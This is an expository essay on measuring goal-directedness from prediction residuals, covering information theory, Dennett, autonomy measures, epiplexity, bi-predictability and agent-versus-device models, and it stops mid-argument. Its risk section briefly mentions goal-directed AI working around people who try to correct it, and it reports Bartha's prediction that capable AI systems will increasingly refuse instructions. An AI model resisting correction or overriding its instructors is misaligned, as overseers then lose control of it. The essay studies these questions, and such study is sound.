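# Measuring goal-directedness through the structure of prediction residuals

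## What the proposal claims and the ideas it rests on

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour works to bring about some outcome. People attribute it to animals, to each other and, increasingly, to AI systems, but they have no agreed way of measuring it. One proposal is to measure it using the mistakes a predictor makes about the system's behaviour. For example, a program might learn from a delivery robot's past trips across a town and then predict its route correctly nine times in ten. According to the proposal, the mispredicted trips, taken together, can reveal whether the robot pursues a goal, and how strongly, as long as they have some structure rather than being noise.

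The one trip in ten that the program gets wrong could have different causes. A worn wheel might slip now and then, leaving the robot in a random side street. Rain on the camera might make puddles look like kerbs, so that the robot turns one street too early on every wet day. Or roadworks and parked vans might block the usual route, and the robot might get round them in a dozen different ways, reaching the customer's door every time. The program scores 90% in all three cases, but only the third gives much reason to talk about goals.

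The proposal combines ideas from information theory, philosophy of mind, blog posts about what makes something seem like an agent, and recent work on AI. Some of these ideas contradict each other, and no single paper sets out the whole proposal.

### Residuals and how to measure them

A predictor is any procedure that takes information about a system and returns a guess, or a set of probabilities, about what the system will do. The prediction residual is the part of the system's behaviour that a stated predictor, the baseline predictor, fails to predict from stated information. A residual is structured if some further variable helps to predict it, such as the weather, the system's own past, or where the system ends up. The baseline predictor must not refer to goals. If it did, it could predict the behaviour that a goal explains, and that behaviour would not appear in the residual.

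Information theory supplies the units. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about it, and Claude Shannon's formula of 1948 for it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values and the answer comes out in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once one knows Y. Say the robot makes half its trips in the morning, and at a certain junction turns left on 80% of morning trips and 20% of afternoon ones. Over the whole day the turn has an entropy of 1 bit, but given the time of day only 0.72 bits remain. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the mutual information between the turn and the time of day, or how much knowing one of them reduces the uncertainty about the other.

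The same arithmetic applies to misses. If a predictor fails on one trip in ten, its record of hits and misses has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per trip. The robot with the wet camera goes wrong on every rainy trip and never on a dry one, so knowing the weather reduces that entropy to zero. Records of weather and addresses don't reduce it at all for the robot with the worn wheel, though data from a sensor on the wheel might.

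A residual always depends on a particular predictor, with particular data and computing power, so a claim like "the robot is 10% unpredictable" is incomplete unless it specifies them. On average, extra data lowers the conditional entropy or leaves it unchanged. The predictability ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach from a given kind of data, and one well-known estimate from mobile-phone records puts it at 93% for people's movements. Knowing the right rule can matter more than data. A computer's "random number generator" is really a short subroutine, and anyone who has its description can produce the same endless series of random-looking digits (Dennett 1991, *Real Patterns*). The predictor's skill also matters. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well as it does.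 Its moves therefore leave a large residual for an ordinary player and none for an exact copy of the machine.

### Why measure goals at all

People want to measure goal-directedness in AI mostly because they are concerned about risk. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) observe in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that many worries about harm from AI depend on it. A system that steers towards an outcome may work around whatever stands in its way, including people who try to correct it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes a range of possible futures, from existential catastrophe as the default to advanced systems that remain more like tools. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen doubts that very capable systems could stay harmless because they lack goals. He argues that to do usefully superhuman work, an algorithm must have some model of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes,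 and that in that sense it is already goal-directed.

Rohin Shah, in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 post about Dennett, notes that the argument for AI risk needs a system to behave in some novel way after deployment. A good summary of past behaviour is therefore not enough. We also need to know why a description in terms of goals fits the system, since that determines whether it will keep fitting. Residuals are appealing partly because they occur where routine no longer predicts behaviour. However, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by probing a model's internal states.

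### Three claims that need different evidence

It is easy to run together three versions of the proposal:

Claim 1: a large residual marks a goal-directed system.

Claim 2: any structured residual marks a goal-directed system.

Claim 3: only a residual whose structure a goal explains marks a goal-directed system.

A machine that tosses a fair coin at every junction is a counterexample to claim 1 as stated, since no predictor without access to the coin does better than chance, yet the machine has no goal. The wet camera is a counterexample to claim 2, because its errors are perfectly regular but are explained by optics. Neither case refutes claim 3, but claim 3 is much harder to support. Counting errors would be enough to support claim 1, and finding a variable that correlates with them would be enough for claim 2. To support claim 3, an investigator must state a goal, show that assuming it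 predicts the errors, and show that no equally simple description without goals predicts them just as well.

Showing that people are hard to predict, and then that the prediction errors are not random, is not enough to conclude that the errors reflect purpose.

### Agency as the power to surprise

In *Surprising a model*, the software engineer Vivek Haldar gives a simple version of claim 1. He concludes that one way to look at agency or free will is as the ability to surprise a predictive model. His example is an experimental feature he tried on his phone while he worked at Google. After perhaps a week of observing him, and with nothing in his calendar to go on, it began reminding him at 5:30 to fetch his children before their daycare closed at 6. His location history was a triangle between home, daycare and office, and he estimated that less than a kilobyte of data could capture most of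 his life. The example fits his conclusion poorly, because fetching children before their daycare closes is strongly goal-directed, and the phone predicted it well.

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a LessWrong post, goes further and makes agency depend on the observer. Its author guesses that agency often just reflects someone's inability to explain and predict what a thing does. Video game characters, for example, seem less like agents the better a player knows their habits. The author excludes plain randomness, since "it behaves randomly" is itself a prediction, and means what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where one cannot form useful probabilities at all.

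In reply to the post, one commenter objected that dice and coins do not strike most people as agents. The commenter suggested that seeming like an agent takes both pattern and unpredictability, so that predictions beat chance but can't be made perfect, especially if an occasional error is very large. That is close to claim 2, though the commenter ended with "Maybe". Another commenter called unpredictability a red herring. A player of a fighting game had described beating friends so easily that they felt like computer opponents, and this commenter replied that the friends seemed mechanical because they were predictably *wrong*. The same commenter had written a simulated robot that hunts for virtual food, knew exactly how it worked, and was still willing to say it had a limited sort of agency. Much of the thread concerns what makes a thing *seem* to have a mind of its own, which is a fact about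 observers and may have little to do with goals.

The nearest thing to a founding paper comes from Ghomshei and Abbaspour (2026), in *Free will as structured unpredictability*. They define free will as the capacity for choices that depart from causal expectation yet remain meaningful in ethical, cultural or creative terms. A navigation program predicts the fastest route, and the driver goes through a festival street instead. To measure the gap they propose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another,

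D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)),

with P for the outcomes that the AI predicts and Q for the choices that people make. What they call volitional entropy is the divergence that predictive models leave unexplained, scaled by its relevance to the context. In their toy example the driver's behaviour becomes a complex number, C + iV, with C bits that the causal model accounts for and V bits of detour. The angle of that number expresses the balance between the two, and their illustrative 34 degrees corresponds to roughly two bits of detour for every three of routine.

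The complex number is notation, and the difficulty lies in V, because the divergence grows as readily when the forecaster is bad as when the driver is creative. If a navigation program's map wrongly showed a bridge as closed, every commuter who crossed it would be counted as exercising free will. Ghomshei and Abbaspour do include a correction for detours that the causal data partly explain (an overlap of 40% cuts the weight of V to 0.6), but whatever the causal model misses for other reasons still counts as volition. They have not tested the framework on data. They also deny that AI has free will, arguing that training data and objectives supply all the structure in a machine's output, and they present the contrast between humans who initiate and machines that optimise as a "normative axiom". That axiom assumes an answer to whether an AI system has goals, so anyone who wants to investigate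 the question will have to drop it.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) expresses a similar mixture in information theory. It requires choice, meaning that an action A does not follow completely from the available state S, so H(A|S) is above zero. It also requires effect, meaning that A changes the next state beyond what S already predicts, so A and the next state share mutual information given S. A further condition requires that uncertainty differ between forward and backward prediction. A coin toss that decides whether a door opens meets both the choice and effect requirements, with one bit each. These requirements identify things that have options and whose actions have consequences, but they don't establish that those things have goals.

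### Dennett's opposite view

Dennett looked for goals in what a predictor gets right. One can predict a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics or, as with an alarm clock, by assuming that it works as designed. One can also adopt what he called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously". Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, and later MacDermott and colleagues have given related ideas a mathematical form.

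An obvious worry is that everything then has goals. Dennett admits that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. He answers that the stance adds nothing in this case, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter rule, under which talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that are otherwise unlike each other. The delivery robot fits this rule rather well, because its dozen detours have little in common as movements except that they end at the same door.

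Dennett accepts that people are often unpredictable. An observer usually can't predict a chess opponent's exact next move, but perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves are reasonable, and an observer who assumes that the opponent wants to win can rule out the rest. On this view, the residual is the uncertainty that remains after that assumption has ruled out most of the possible moves.

*Real Patterns* counts a pattern in data as real if there is a description of the data shorter than sending it bit by bit. Dennett's example is a grid of 900 black and white dots that form a row of bars, with some dots flipped at random. Sending the grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are flipped, one can instead send "bars" and a list of exceptions, and by Shannon's formula the list takes only about 73 bits. With a quarter of the dots flipped the list takes about 730 bits, and with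 half flipped this description is no shorter than the grid. The list of exceptions is a residual. Dennett then imagines two observers, Jones, who uses a simple pattern and tolerates its errors, and Brown, who has found some periodicity in those errors. "What you call noise, Jones, is actually pattern," says Brown. Jones replies that his cruder system is quicker to use and makes him just as rich when he bets on it. The structure Brown has found in the residual has nothing to do with goals.

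The two traditions seem to contradict each other. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) argues that if an agent is something whose behaviour no short formula can describe, then an ideal optimiser is not an agent, because it always acts rationally and predictably. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes Dennett's side for AI. He argues that we should ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent, rather than whether it is unpredictable.

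Part of the contradiction goes away once we specify what is unpredictable. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines riding to the airport through an unfamiliar city while a friend drives. He cannot predict any single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive, and he would predict the same from any other starting point. A model that predicts turns without using goals would leave a large residual here, and the destination would explain much of it, which is claim 3. Commenters pointed out that a pinball's path is also hard to predict and that the ball also ends up in the hole. One of them replied that you can work out where the ball will finish from the probability of each bounce, without considering the end, whereas to predict how a game will end for the chess champion Garry Kasparov, you need to know that he is trying to win.

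The remaining disagreement is about predictors that are almost never wrong. Dennett borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick the idea of Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, including how a stockbroker's fingers move as he dials to order 500 shares. Their residual is zero, so a measure based on it would assign the stockbroker no goals. Dennett thinks the Martians would miss the objective fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order. The LessWrong post accepts the opposite conclusion, that humans are automatons to a good enough predictor. Anyone who measures goals by residuals must either choose between these answers or fix the baseline predictor beforehand and accept that the score is relative to it.

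## Separating structure from randomness in what a predictor misses

One way to fix the baseline beforehand is to choose the strongest predictor that knows nothing about goals: one that has seen everything the system has done so far and makes perfect use of it. Even this predictor will usually be unsure about the next act. Its average uncertainty per act is the entropy rate,

h = H(present | past),

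where "past" means the system's whole history. One can reach the same number by taking the entropy of blocks of L acts in a row, dividing by L, and letting L grow. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy rate of 0.88 bits per toss, since earlier tosses are no help with the next one. A machine that turns left and right alternately has an entropy rate of zero, although anyone who counted its turns without looking at their order would take it for a fair coin.

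The entropy rate measures the size of the ideal predictor's residual but not its kind. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, describe three sources of 0s and 1s that behave differently. The Golden Mean Process picks 0 or 1 with equal chance, except that it always produces a 1 after a 0. The Even Process produces 1s only in runs of even length. A third source outputs the results of two fair coin tosses, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and repeats. All three have an entropy rate of exactly two-thirds of a bit per symbol, so a score based on claim 1 would be the same for each.

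### Surprises that matter later

James, Ellison and Crutchfield (2011), in *Anatomy of a Bit*, split the entropy rate into two parts:

H(present | past) = I(present; future | past) + H(present | past, future).

The mutual information on the right is the part of the surprise that also carries information about the future. The remaining entropy, which they call ephemeral, leaves no trace in anything that happens afterwards. The equation follows directly from the definition of mutual information. If one act were deleted from a long record, the ephemeral part would be whatever someone couldn't recover about it from everything before and after the gap.

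Two machines can have the same residual but differ in how much of it informs the future. The coin-and-copy machine flips a fair coin on every odd step, turns left or right accordingly, and repeats that turn on the even step. The coin-and-left machine also turns by coin flip on odd steps, but always turns left on even ones. For either machine, a predictor given the past misses one bit on each odd step and nothing on each even step, so the residual is 0.5 bits per step. In the coin-and-copy record, a deleted odd-numbered turn can be recovered from the next turn, so all 0.5 bits inform the future. In the coin-and-left record, no later turn depends on the flip, so all 0.5 bits are ephemeral.

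Neither machine has a goal, so the coin-and-copy machine is another counterexample to claim 2. Its residual is as structured as possible, and that structure comes from repetition.

The same thing happens in less artificial cases. James and colleagues calculated the split for the Golden Mean and Even Processes, which have the same entropy rate and the same overall proportion of 1s. In the Golden Mean Process, 0.21 bits of the residual carry information about the future and 0.46 are ephemeral. In the Even Process, all 0.67 bits carry information about the future, because the lengths of the runs on either side of a hidden symbol always determine what it was.

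The split can class goal-directed behaviour as either structured or ephemeral, depending on what the investigator counts as one act. When the delivery robot leaves its usual route to get round roadworks or a parked van, it must later make other turns to compensate. If the record lists every turn, the first turn of a detour helps predict the turns that follow, which is the kind of structure one would hope to find in a system with a destination. If the record lists one route per trip and the obstructions change from day to day, today's detour doesn't help predict tomorrow's, and the same behaviour looks ephemeral.

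James and colleagues also identify information that the past shares with the future but that the present observation doesn't reveal. The Golden Mean Process has none, because its last symbol is all one needs to predict what follows. The Even Process has 0.67 bits, because a single 1 doesn't reveal whether it is the first or second of a pair, so the process's internal state must store that. In their view, this is why observers need models with hidden states rather than just lists of observations. A destination that the robot received at the depot and that its current turn doesn't reveal would be information of this kind.

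All of this assumes that the statistics of the process stay the same over time. The assumption fails if the system learns or receives new instructions halfway through. The calculation then needs a stretch of the record in which behaviour has settled.

### When structure passes for noise

Every observer has a finite record of the past and limited computing power. Crutchfield and Feldman list the reasons why a process can look random. The observer may not know the process's rules, may represent the process in an unhelpful way, may have too few measurements, or may have everything needed for a prediction but find the calculation too hard. The process may also be chaotic and amplify differences too small to see. Apart from chaos, these reasons mostly concern the observer.

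They calculate exactly how large an error one of these failings causes. Let E be the mutual information between a process's past and its future, a measure of the process's memory. An observer who divides the entropy of blocks of length L by L, as if the process had no memory, overestimates the entropy rate by E/L bits per symbol, once L is long enough to contain the whole pattern. For example, a sequence that repeats the same 16 symbols forever has no randomness, and its memory is 4 bits, enough to specify which of the 16 positions it has reached. An observer who uses blocks of 16 will report an entropy rate of 0.25 bits per symbol instead of zero. With blocks of 160, the error falls to 0.025 bits per symbol.

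A predictor with a short memory can miss some structure completely. In the source that tosses two coins and then compares them, every third symbol is fully determined by the two before it. But a predictor that uses only the previous symbol does no better than chance, because any two neighbouring symbols are independent. The Thue–Morse sequence is a harder case. It starts with a 1 and grows by repeatedly replacing every 1 with 10 and every 0 with 01. The sequence is fully deterministic, but a predictor that sees the previous ten symbols still has about 0.17 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and halving that uncertainty takes roughly twice the memory each time.

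An observer can also make the opposite mistake of assuming more memory than the data have so far revealed. The observer then underestimates the entropy rate, and the process looks more predictable than it is. Crutchfield and Feldman compare this to over-fitting. Anyone who looks for structure in a residual runs this risk, because some variable is bound to fit when the record is short and the list of candidates is long. The usual safeguard is to test the pattern on fresh data.

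Hard calculations cause a deeper problem than short records. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a much longer string. By definition, no test that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some power of the seed's length) can distinguish the output from real coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to no polynomial-time program being able to predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the whole string contains only 256 bits of uncertainty for someone who knows the generator and has unlimited computing power, but about a million for everyone else. Such generators are only conjectured to exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them.

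Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this into a general way of dividing data into structure and noise for an observer with limited computing power. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the data X, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X).

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. This is much like Dennett's description of his grid of dots as "bars" plus a list of exceptions, except that the description must also be quick to use. Finzi and colleagues call the first term, for the best program, the epiplexity of the data, and the second its time-bounded entropy. They prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy close to the full length of the string and epiplexity barely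 above a constant. An observer with limited computing power can learn essentially nothing from that output, even though a short program produced it.

The researchers also tested the idea on cellular automata. In these, each cell in a row is on or off, and a fixed rule sets its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 the models soon learned to predict perfectly, so there was little structure to learn and little noise. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and the data had high epiplexity and moderate entropy. The three rules are about equally simple to write down, and none involves chance.

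In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the curve of a model's loss during training. The area between the curve and its final level roughly indicates how much the model has learned. A more rigorous method, which compares a student model with a teacher at every step, usually gives a figure several times smaller but often ranks datasets in the same order. The method could be applied fairly directly to a prediction residual by training a second model on what the baseline predictor missed and seeing how long it keeps improving. Epiplexity typically rises and time-bounded entropy falls with more computing power, so the result would mean little unless the compute budget were reported with it.

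One of their experiments is particularly relevant to goals. They trained models on records of online chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the order reversed. Working out the final position from the moves is routine. Inferring the moves from the final position is harder, and the models trained in that direction faced more entropy but also learned more structure. Explaining acts by their outcome means working in this harder direction, from the outcome back to the acts. At small computing budgets the difference between the two formats disappeared, presumably because the models learned only surface statistics. A weak predictor could therefore miss the structure that a goal would explain.

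A residual that looks like pure noise does not rule out goals. A robot could use a pseudorandom generator to choose among equally good routes and still reach the right door every time, but no practical analysis of its turns alone would find a pattern in the choices. High epiplexity doesn't establish a goal either, because it measures how much there is to learn. The cellular automaton rule 54 has plenty of structure to learn but no goal.

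### The system's own past as the missing variable

Researchers in artificial life have taken the environment as the baseline, measured how much of a system's behaviour it leaves unexplained, and then checked whether the system's own past explains this residual. If it does, the system is to some extent determining itself.

Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost proposed a measure of this kind in *Autonomy* (2008). They define the autonomy of a system as the mutual information between its consecutive states, given the history of its environment:

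A = H(state now | environment's history) − H(state now | previous state, environment's history).

A machine that tosses a coin at every step scores zero, because its previous state does not help to predict the next one. A machine that only mirrors its surroundings also scores zero, because the environment already predicts everything it does. This improves on counting errors, but the coin-and-copy machine scores 0.5 bits per step if the step number counts as part of the environment, while the coin-and-left machine scores zero. The measure separates the two much as the split of the entropy rate does, and neither method refers to a goal.

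The formula's inventors say it works well when the system can't influence its environment and the two don't combine to produce effects that neither could produce alone. When a system fully controls its environment, they think it should get credit for what the environment does, so they recommend leaving the environment's history out. Most interesting systems are somewhere in between. A driver and the surrounding traffic react to each other, for example, so an investigator can't tell from a correlation between them which one is responsible. An investigator who knows how the parts interact can find out with a causal version of the measure, but joint effects that neither side produces alone remain a problem.

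Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared this measure with many others on small artificial agents that had evolved to navigate a simulated space. The agents were deterministic, so the same internal state and input always led to the same next state. This makes the subtracted term in the formula zero, and the autonomy score is purely a residual, the uncertainty that remains about the agent after accounting for its recent sensory inputs.

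After accounting for four steps of sensory history, Albantakis found about 1 bit of "autonomous" information in the agents that needed memory for their task and about none in those that didn't. But she thinks this bit was probably information the agents had picked up from the environment earlier, and that it might vanish if more history were included. With a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system.

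This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to find goals this way. If the delivery robot got its destination from a dispatcher this morning, a short record of its surroundings leaves the destination out, and the robot looks autonomous. A longer record includes the dispatcher's message, and the apparent autonomy disappears, although the robot is pursuing the same destination. A trained AI system presumably owes most of its aims to its training, so a complete enough history would account for them too. Albantakis also discusses a companion measure, which subtracts the autonomy score from the total mutual information between consecutive states and is meant to capture how far the system models its environment. As the record grew, information about the robot's destination would count toward this measure instead of the autonomy score. *Autonomy*, Bertschinger's short 2009 research report for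 the Max Planck Society, already describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

*Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (Seth, 2007) develops a similar idea using Granger causality. It defines a system as autonomous if the system's own past improves predictions of its future beyond what external variables alone allow. Seth compares two regressions, one that predicts the system's next value from the past of the external variables and another that adds the system's own past. The more the addition reduces the prediction errors, the higher the score, which Seth calls G-autonomy. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, by Barnett, Barrett and Seth, later showed that Granger causality and its information-theoretic counterpart are equivalent when the variables are normally distributed, so G-autonomy is closely related to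 the 2008 measure.

*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) applies the method to a simulated world of predators and prey, in which evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy. This is some evidence that systems that are better at getting what they need also depend more on their own past. But a system without goals can also have a high autonomy score. For example, the temperature of a hot bath an hour ago predicts its current temperature far better than a recent reading from a thermometer on the wall does.

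*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) brought this line of work to AI by tracking the autonomy of reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn from rewards) during training. The agent had to collect food in one environment and imitate a repeating sequence of actions in the other. Collecting food is a goal in the ordinary sense, but even a music box can reproduce a sequence, and its last few notes predict the next one much better than its surroundings do.

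### Bi-predictability

Wael Hafez, Amir Nazeri and colleagues start from the whole loop of observation, action and outcome. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* they define bi-predictability as

P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)),

where S is the state available to the agent, A its action, and S′ the state that follows. The numerator is how much the state and action together reduce uncertainty about the outcome. The denominator adds up all the uncertainty in the loop.

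P can never exceed 0.5 in any system that obeys ordinary, non-quantum probability. The numerator can't be larger than H(S′), because one can't learn more about the outcome than there is to know. Nor can it be larger than H(S) + H(A), because the state and action can't supply more information than they contain. These two limits add up to the denominator, so the smaller of them is at most half of it. To reach 0.5, the state and action must fix the outcome completely, and the outcome must in turn reveal exactly which state and action led to it. (With quantum entropies, a maximally entangled pair of particles reaches 1.)

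The main empirical finding is that P is lower when a system selects actions. The team simulated a double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, 600 times and found an average P of about 0.47 to 0.48, even when the motion was chaotic. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner controlled by a trained program, P was 0.33. They attribute the gap to agency, reasoning that actions give a system more freedom and so make it less predictable.

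Much of the gap comes from the formula itself. In a system that has reached a steady state, S and S′ have the same entropy, s. The numerator is then at most s, and the denominator is 2s + H(A), so P can't exceed 1/(2 + H(A)/s). Any variation in what is labelled "action" lowers this limit, whether or not it serves a purpose. The door that opens or closes on the toss of a fair coin is again an example, this time with one toss a minute. The door's previous position, the toss and the door's new position each have 1 bit of entropy. The toss determines the new position, so the numerator is 1 bit and P is one third, the same as for the trained runner.

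Besides meeting the choice and effect requirements, the door passes the paper's remaining test for agency, that forward and backward uncertainty differ. The paper measures the difference as

ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′).

ΔH simplifies to H(S′) − H(S, A). In a settled system that equals −H(A | S), which is the choice requirement with a minus sign. A system that has choice therefore passes automatically, and one with no action variable comes out near zero, as the pendulum did. ΔH is −1 bit for the door, and the team measured −0.56 for HalfCheetah.

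Measurement choices complicate the comparison further. For the pendulum, the team took a reading every millisecond, sorted each of four coordinates into 16 bins, and analysed 300 readings at a time. Between readings, the pendulum nearly always stays in the same bin or moves to an adjacent one, so almost any smooth motion would score close to 0.5. For HalfCheetah, they used only three bins per variable because estimates with four were unreliable. With bins that coarse, two states that call for different actions may fall into the same bin, which can make a program appear to choose. Crutchfield and Feldman describe the same problem, in which structure looks random because of how an observer measures it.

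P does seem useful for detecting when something has gone wrong. The researchers disturbed HalfCheetah with stronger gravity, pushes to the body, and noise in its sensors and motors. A monitor based on P and its components detected 89% of the disturbances, with a median delay of 42 measurement windows, while one that used only the program's reward detected 44%, with a median delay of 184. Part of this lead arises because an alarm on any of four signals counted as a detection, but P alone also did better than reward alone, with a delay of 74 windows.

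They then had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, hold conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, for 4,574 turns in total. P, which they calculated from word-fragment frequencies, detected every contradiction, change of topic and non sequitur that they inserted. It correlated with a standard measure of textual similarity in 29 of 34 conditions, but with a judge's ratings of quality in only 15. One would expect this from a measure of how tightly the two sides of a conversation fit together. They can fit together tightly whether or not either side is trying to achieve anything.

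### Whether agency needs surprise

Bartha (2026), in *A structural account of agency, with implications for alignment*, goes further and makes surprise a necessary condition for agency. He requires a definition of agency to fit everything that is plausibly an agent, from RNA and bacteria to people and corporations, and calls this requirement universal coverage. He argues that definitions based on reward, prediction or minimising surprise fail it, because RNA has no reward, bacteria don't predict in any rich sense, and corporations don't minimise surprise. His own definition requires a causal loop that runs through the agent and part of its environment, keeps itself going by its own activity, and maintains "sustained mutual surprisal" between the two sides. The sides must share some information, but neither may become fully predictable from the other.

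Bartha openly says that he reaches this condition by elimination and does not derive it from first principles. But elimination can only show that a condition is compatible with the examples. A definition that kept the self-sustaining loop and dropped the surprise would still cover RNA, bacteria, people and corporations, so the requirement of universal coverage gives no reason to include surprise. Every agent anyone has met may be somewhat unpredictable simply because the world is complicated and observers are limited.

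A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly has one fixed reply to every position and never loses, whatever its opponent tries. Its move is certain once the position is known, so it fails Bartha's condition, yet "it is trying not to lose" describes its behaviour compactly and accurately. Bartha could reply that the program is not an agent, as he already says of a robot driving in well-modelled traffic and a language model predicting text of the kind it trained on. That reply is consistent, but it uses the condition to decide which cases count as agents, so those cases can no longer serve as evidence for the condition.

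Reinforcement learning, control theory and several theories of the brain all describe agents as minimising something. His second argument is that at the perfect minimum the surprise would vanish and the agent would no longer be an agent. He thinks this is why engineers keep adding devices such as exploration bonuses, which reward a program for trying unfamiliar actions and so keep it from reaching that minimum. The more usual explanation is that a learner that never tries anything new won't discover better options. After training, engineers can often turn the exploration off, and the program still reaches its goal, frequently more reliably than before.

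Bartha also cites bi-predictability as independent support for the claim that agency requires uncertainty. But P falls whenever a varying action is included in the sum, and it falls just as far for a door controlled by coin flips. At most, this shows that variable actions add uncertainty, not that agency requires it.

He argues that a car that can notice when its planned route no longer matches the road has the same capacity it would need to notice when an instruction no longer matches what the instructor intended, and to act otherwise. He therefore predicts that in AI systems the ability to handle demanding, open-ended tasks and the capacity to refuse instructions will rise together, and he accepts that a highly capable system with a markedly lower capacity for refusal would prove him wrong. This prediction is worth testing, but even if the two did rise together, a better understanding of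 instructions could explain both without any appeal to surprise.

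## Measuring goals by how well they predict behaviour

Anyone who has a perfect noughts-and-crosses program's table of replies can predict its every move, leaving no residual. Without the table, they can still predict its moves well by assuming that it is trying not to lose. Two formal measures score how well a goal predicts behaviour in this way. Both follow Dennett in tying goals to predictive success, and both require an investigator to list candidate goals and work out how a system with each goal would behave.

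### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* compares two ways of describing a system. A device model is a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". An agent model states what the system is trying to achieve and leaves the observer to work out which actions would achieve it. Any system can be described both ways, but one description may be much simpler. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because its two descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, includes a neural network that can choose a strong move just by reacting to the position, without looking ahead. Yet describing the network as a device means listing a huge number of weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is six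 words long.

Orseau and colleagues imagine an observer who uses many models of both kinds at once. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives each device model d a weight w, and then averages their predictions:

M_device(outputs | inputs) = Σ w · d(outputs | inputs).

A similar average, M_agent, covers the agent models, with one or more for each candidate goal. If the observer starts out undecided between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

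P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_device + M_agent).

The negative log-likelihood, −ln M, is easier to work with. It is the sum of a model's surprisal over all actions, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and lower is better. A difference of 1 nat multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring model by about 2.7, and a difference of 7 nats multiplies them by about 1,100.

The test used a small grid with walls, four coloured balloons and a triangle that an experimenter could move along any path. The device models used only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations, and for each one the models learned how often each move followed. The agent models had four possible goals, one for each balloon. In these models, the triangle makes a best move towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε,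 where every value of ε was equally likely in advance.

| Path | Device models (nats) | Agent models (nats) | Device minus agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 18.0 | 37.5 | −19.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Clumsy route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.5 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | −25.5 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | −2.5 |

On the straight path, the lead of 6.9 nats makes the triangle about 940 times more likely to be an agent than a device. On the clumsy route, which took 66 steps where 36 would have done, the odds in favour of an agent are nearly 100,000 to 1. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so reaching it is strong evidence of a goal, even with many wasted moves. The difference between the columns therefore measures how much evidence a record contains, not how well the triangle pursues its goal. A longer or harder trip can contain more evidence.

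The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts the wall-following triangle's path better than any of the four balloons does as a goal, though an onlooker might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. On the 25-step circling path, the agent models did worse than assigning equal probability to the four moves, which would have given a total log loss of 25 × ln 4, or 34.7 nats.

### How this relates to residuals

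The device models do not include goals, so their prediction error is a prediction residual. This residual is almost the same for the circling path (18.0 nats) and the straight path (18.2 nats), but nearly eight times as large for the random path. Under Claim 1, that a large residual marks a goal-directed system, the random path would rank as by far the most goal-directed and the other two would be almost tied. The agent models distinguish those two, because assuming a goal reduces surprise by 6.9 nats for the straight path and increases it by 19.5 nats for the circling path.

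One can write any device residual as a sum:

device misses = (device misses − agent misses) + agent misses.

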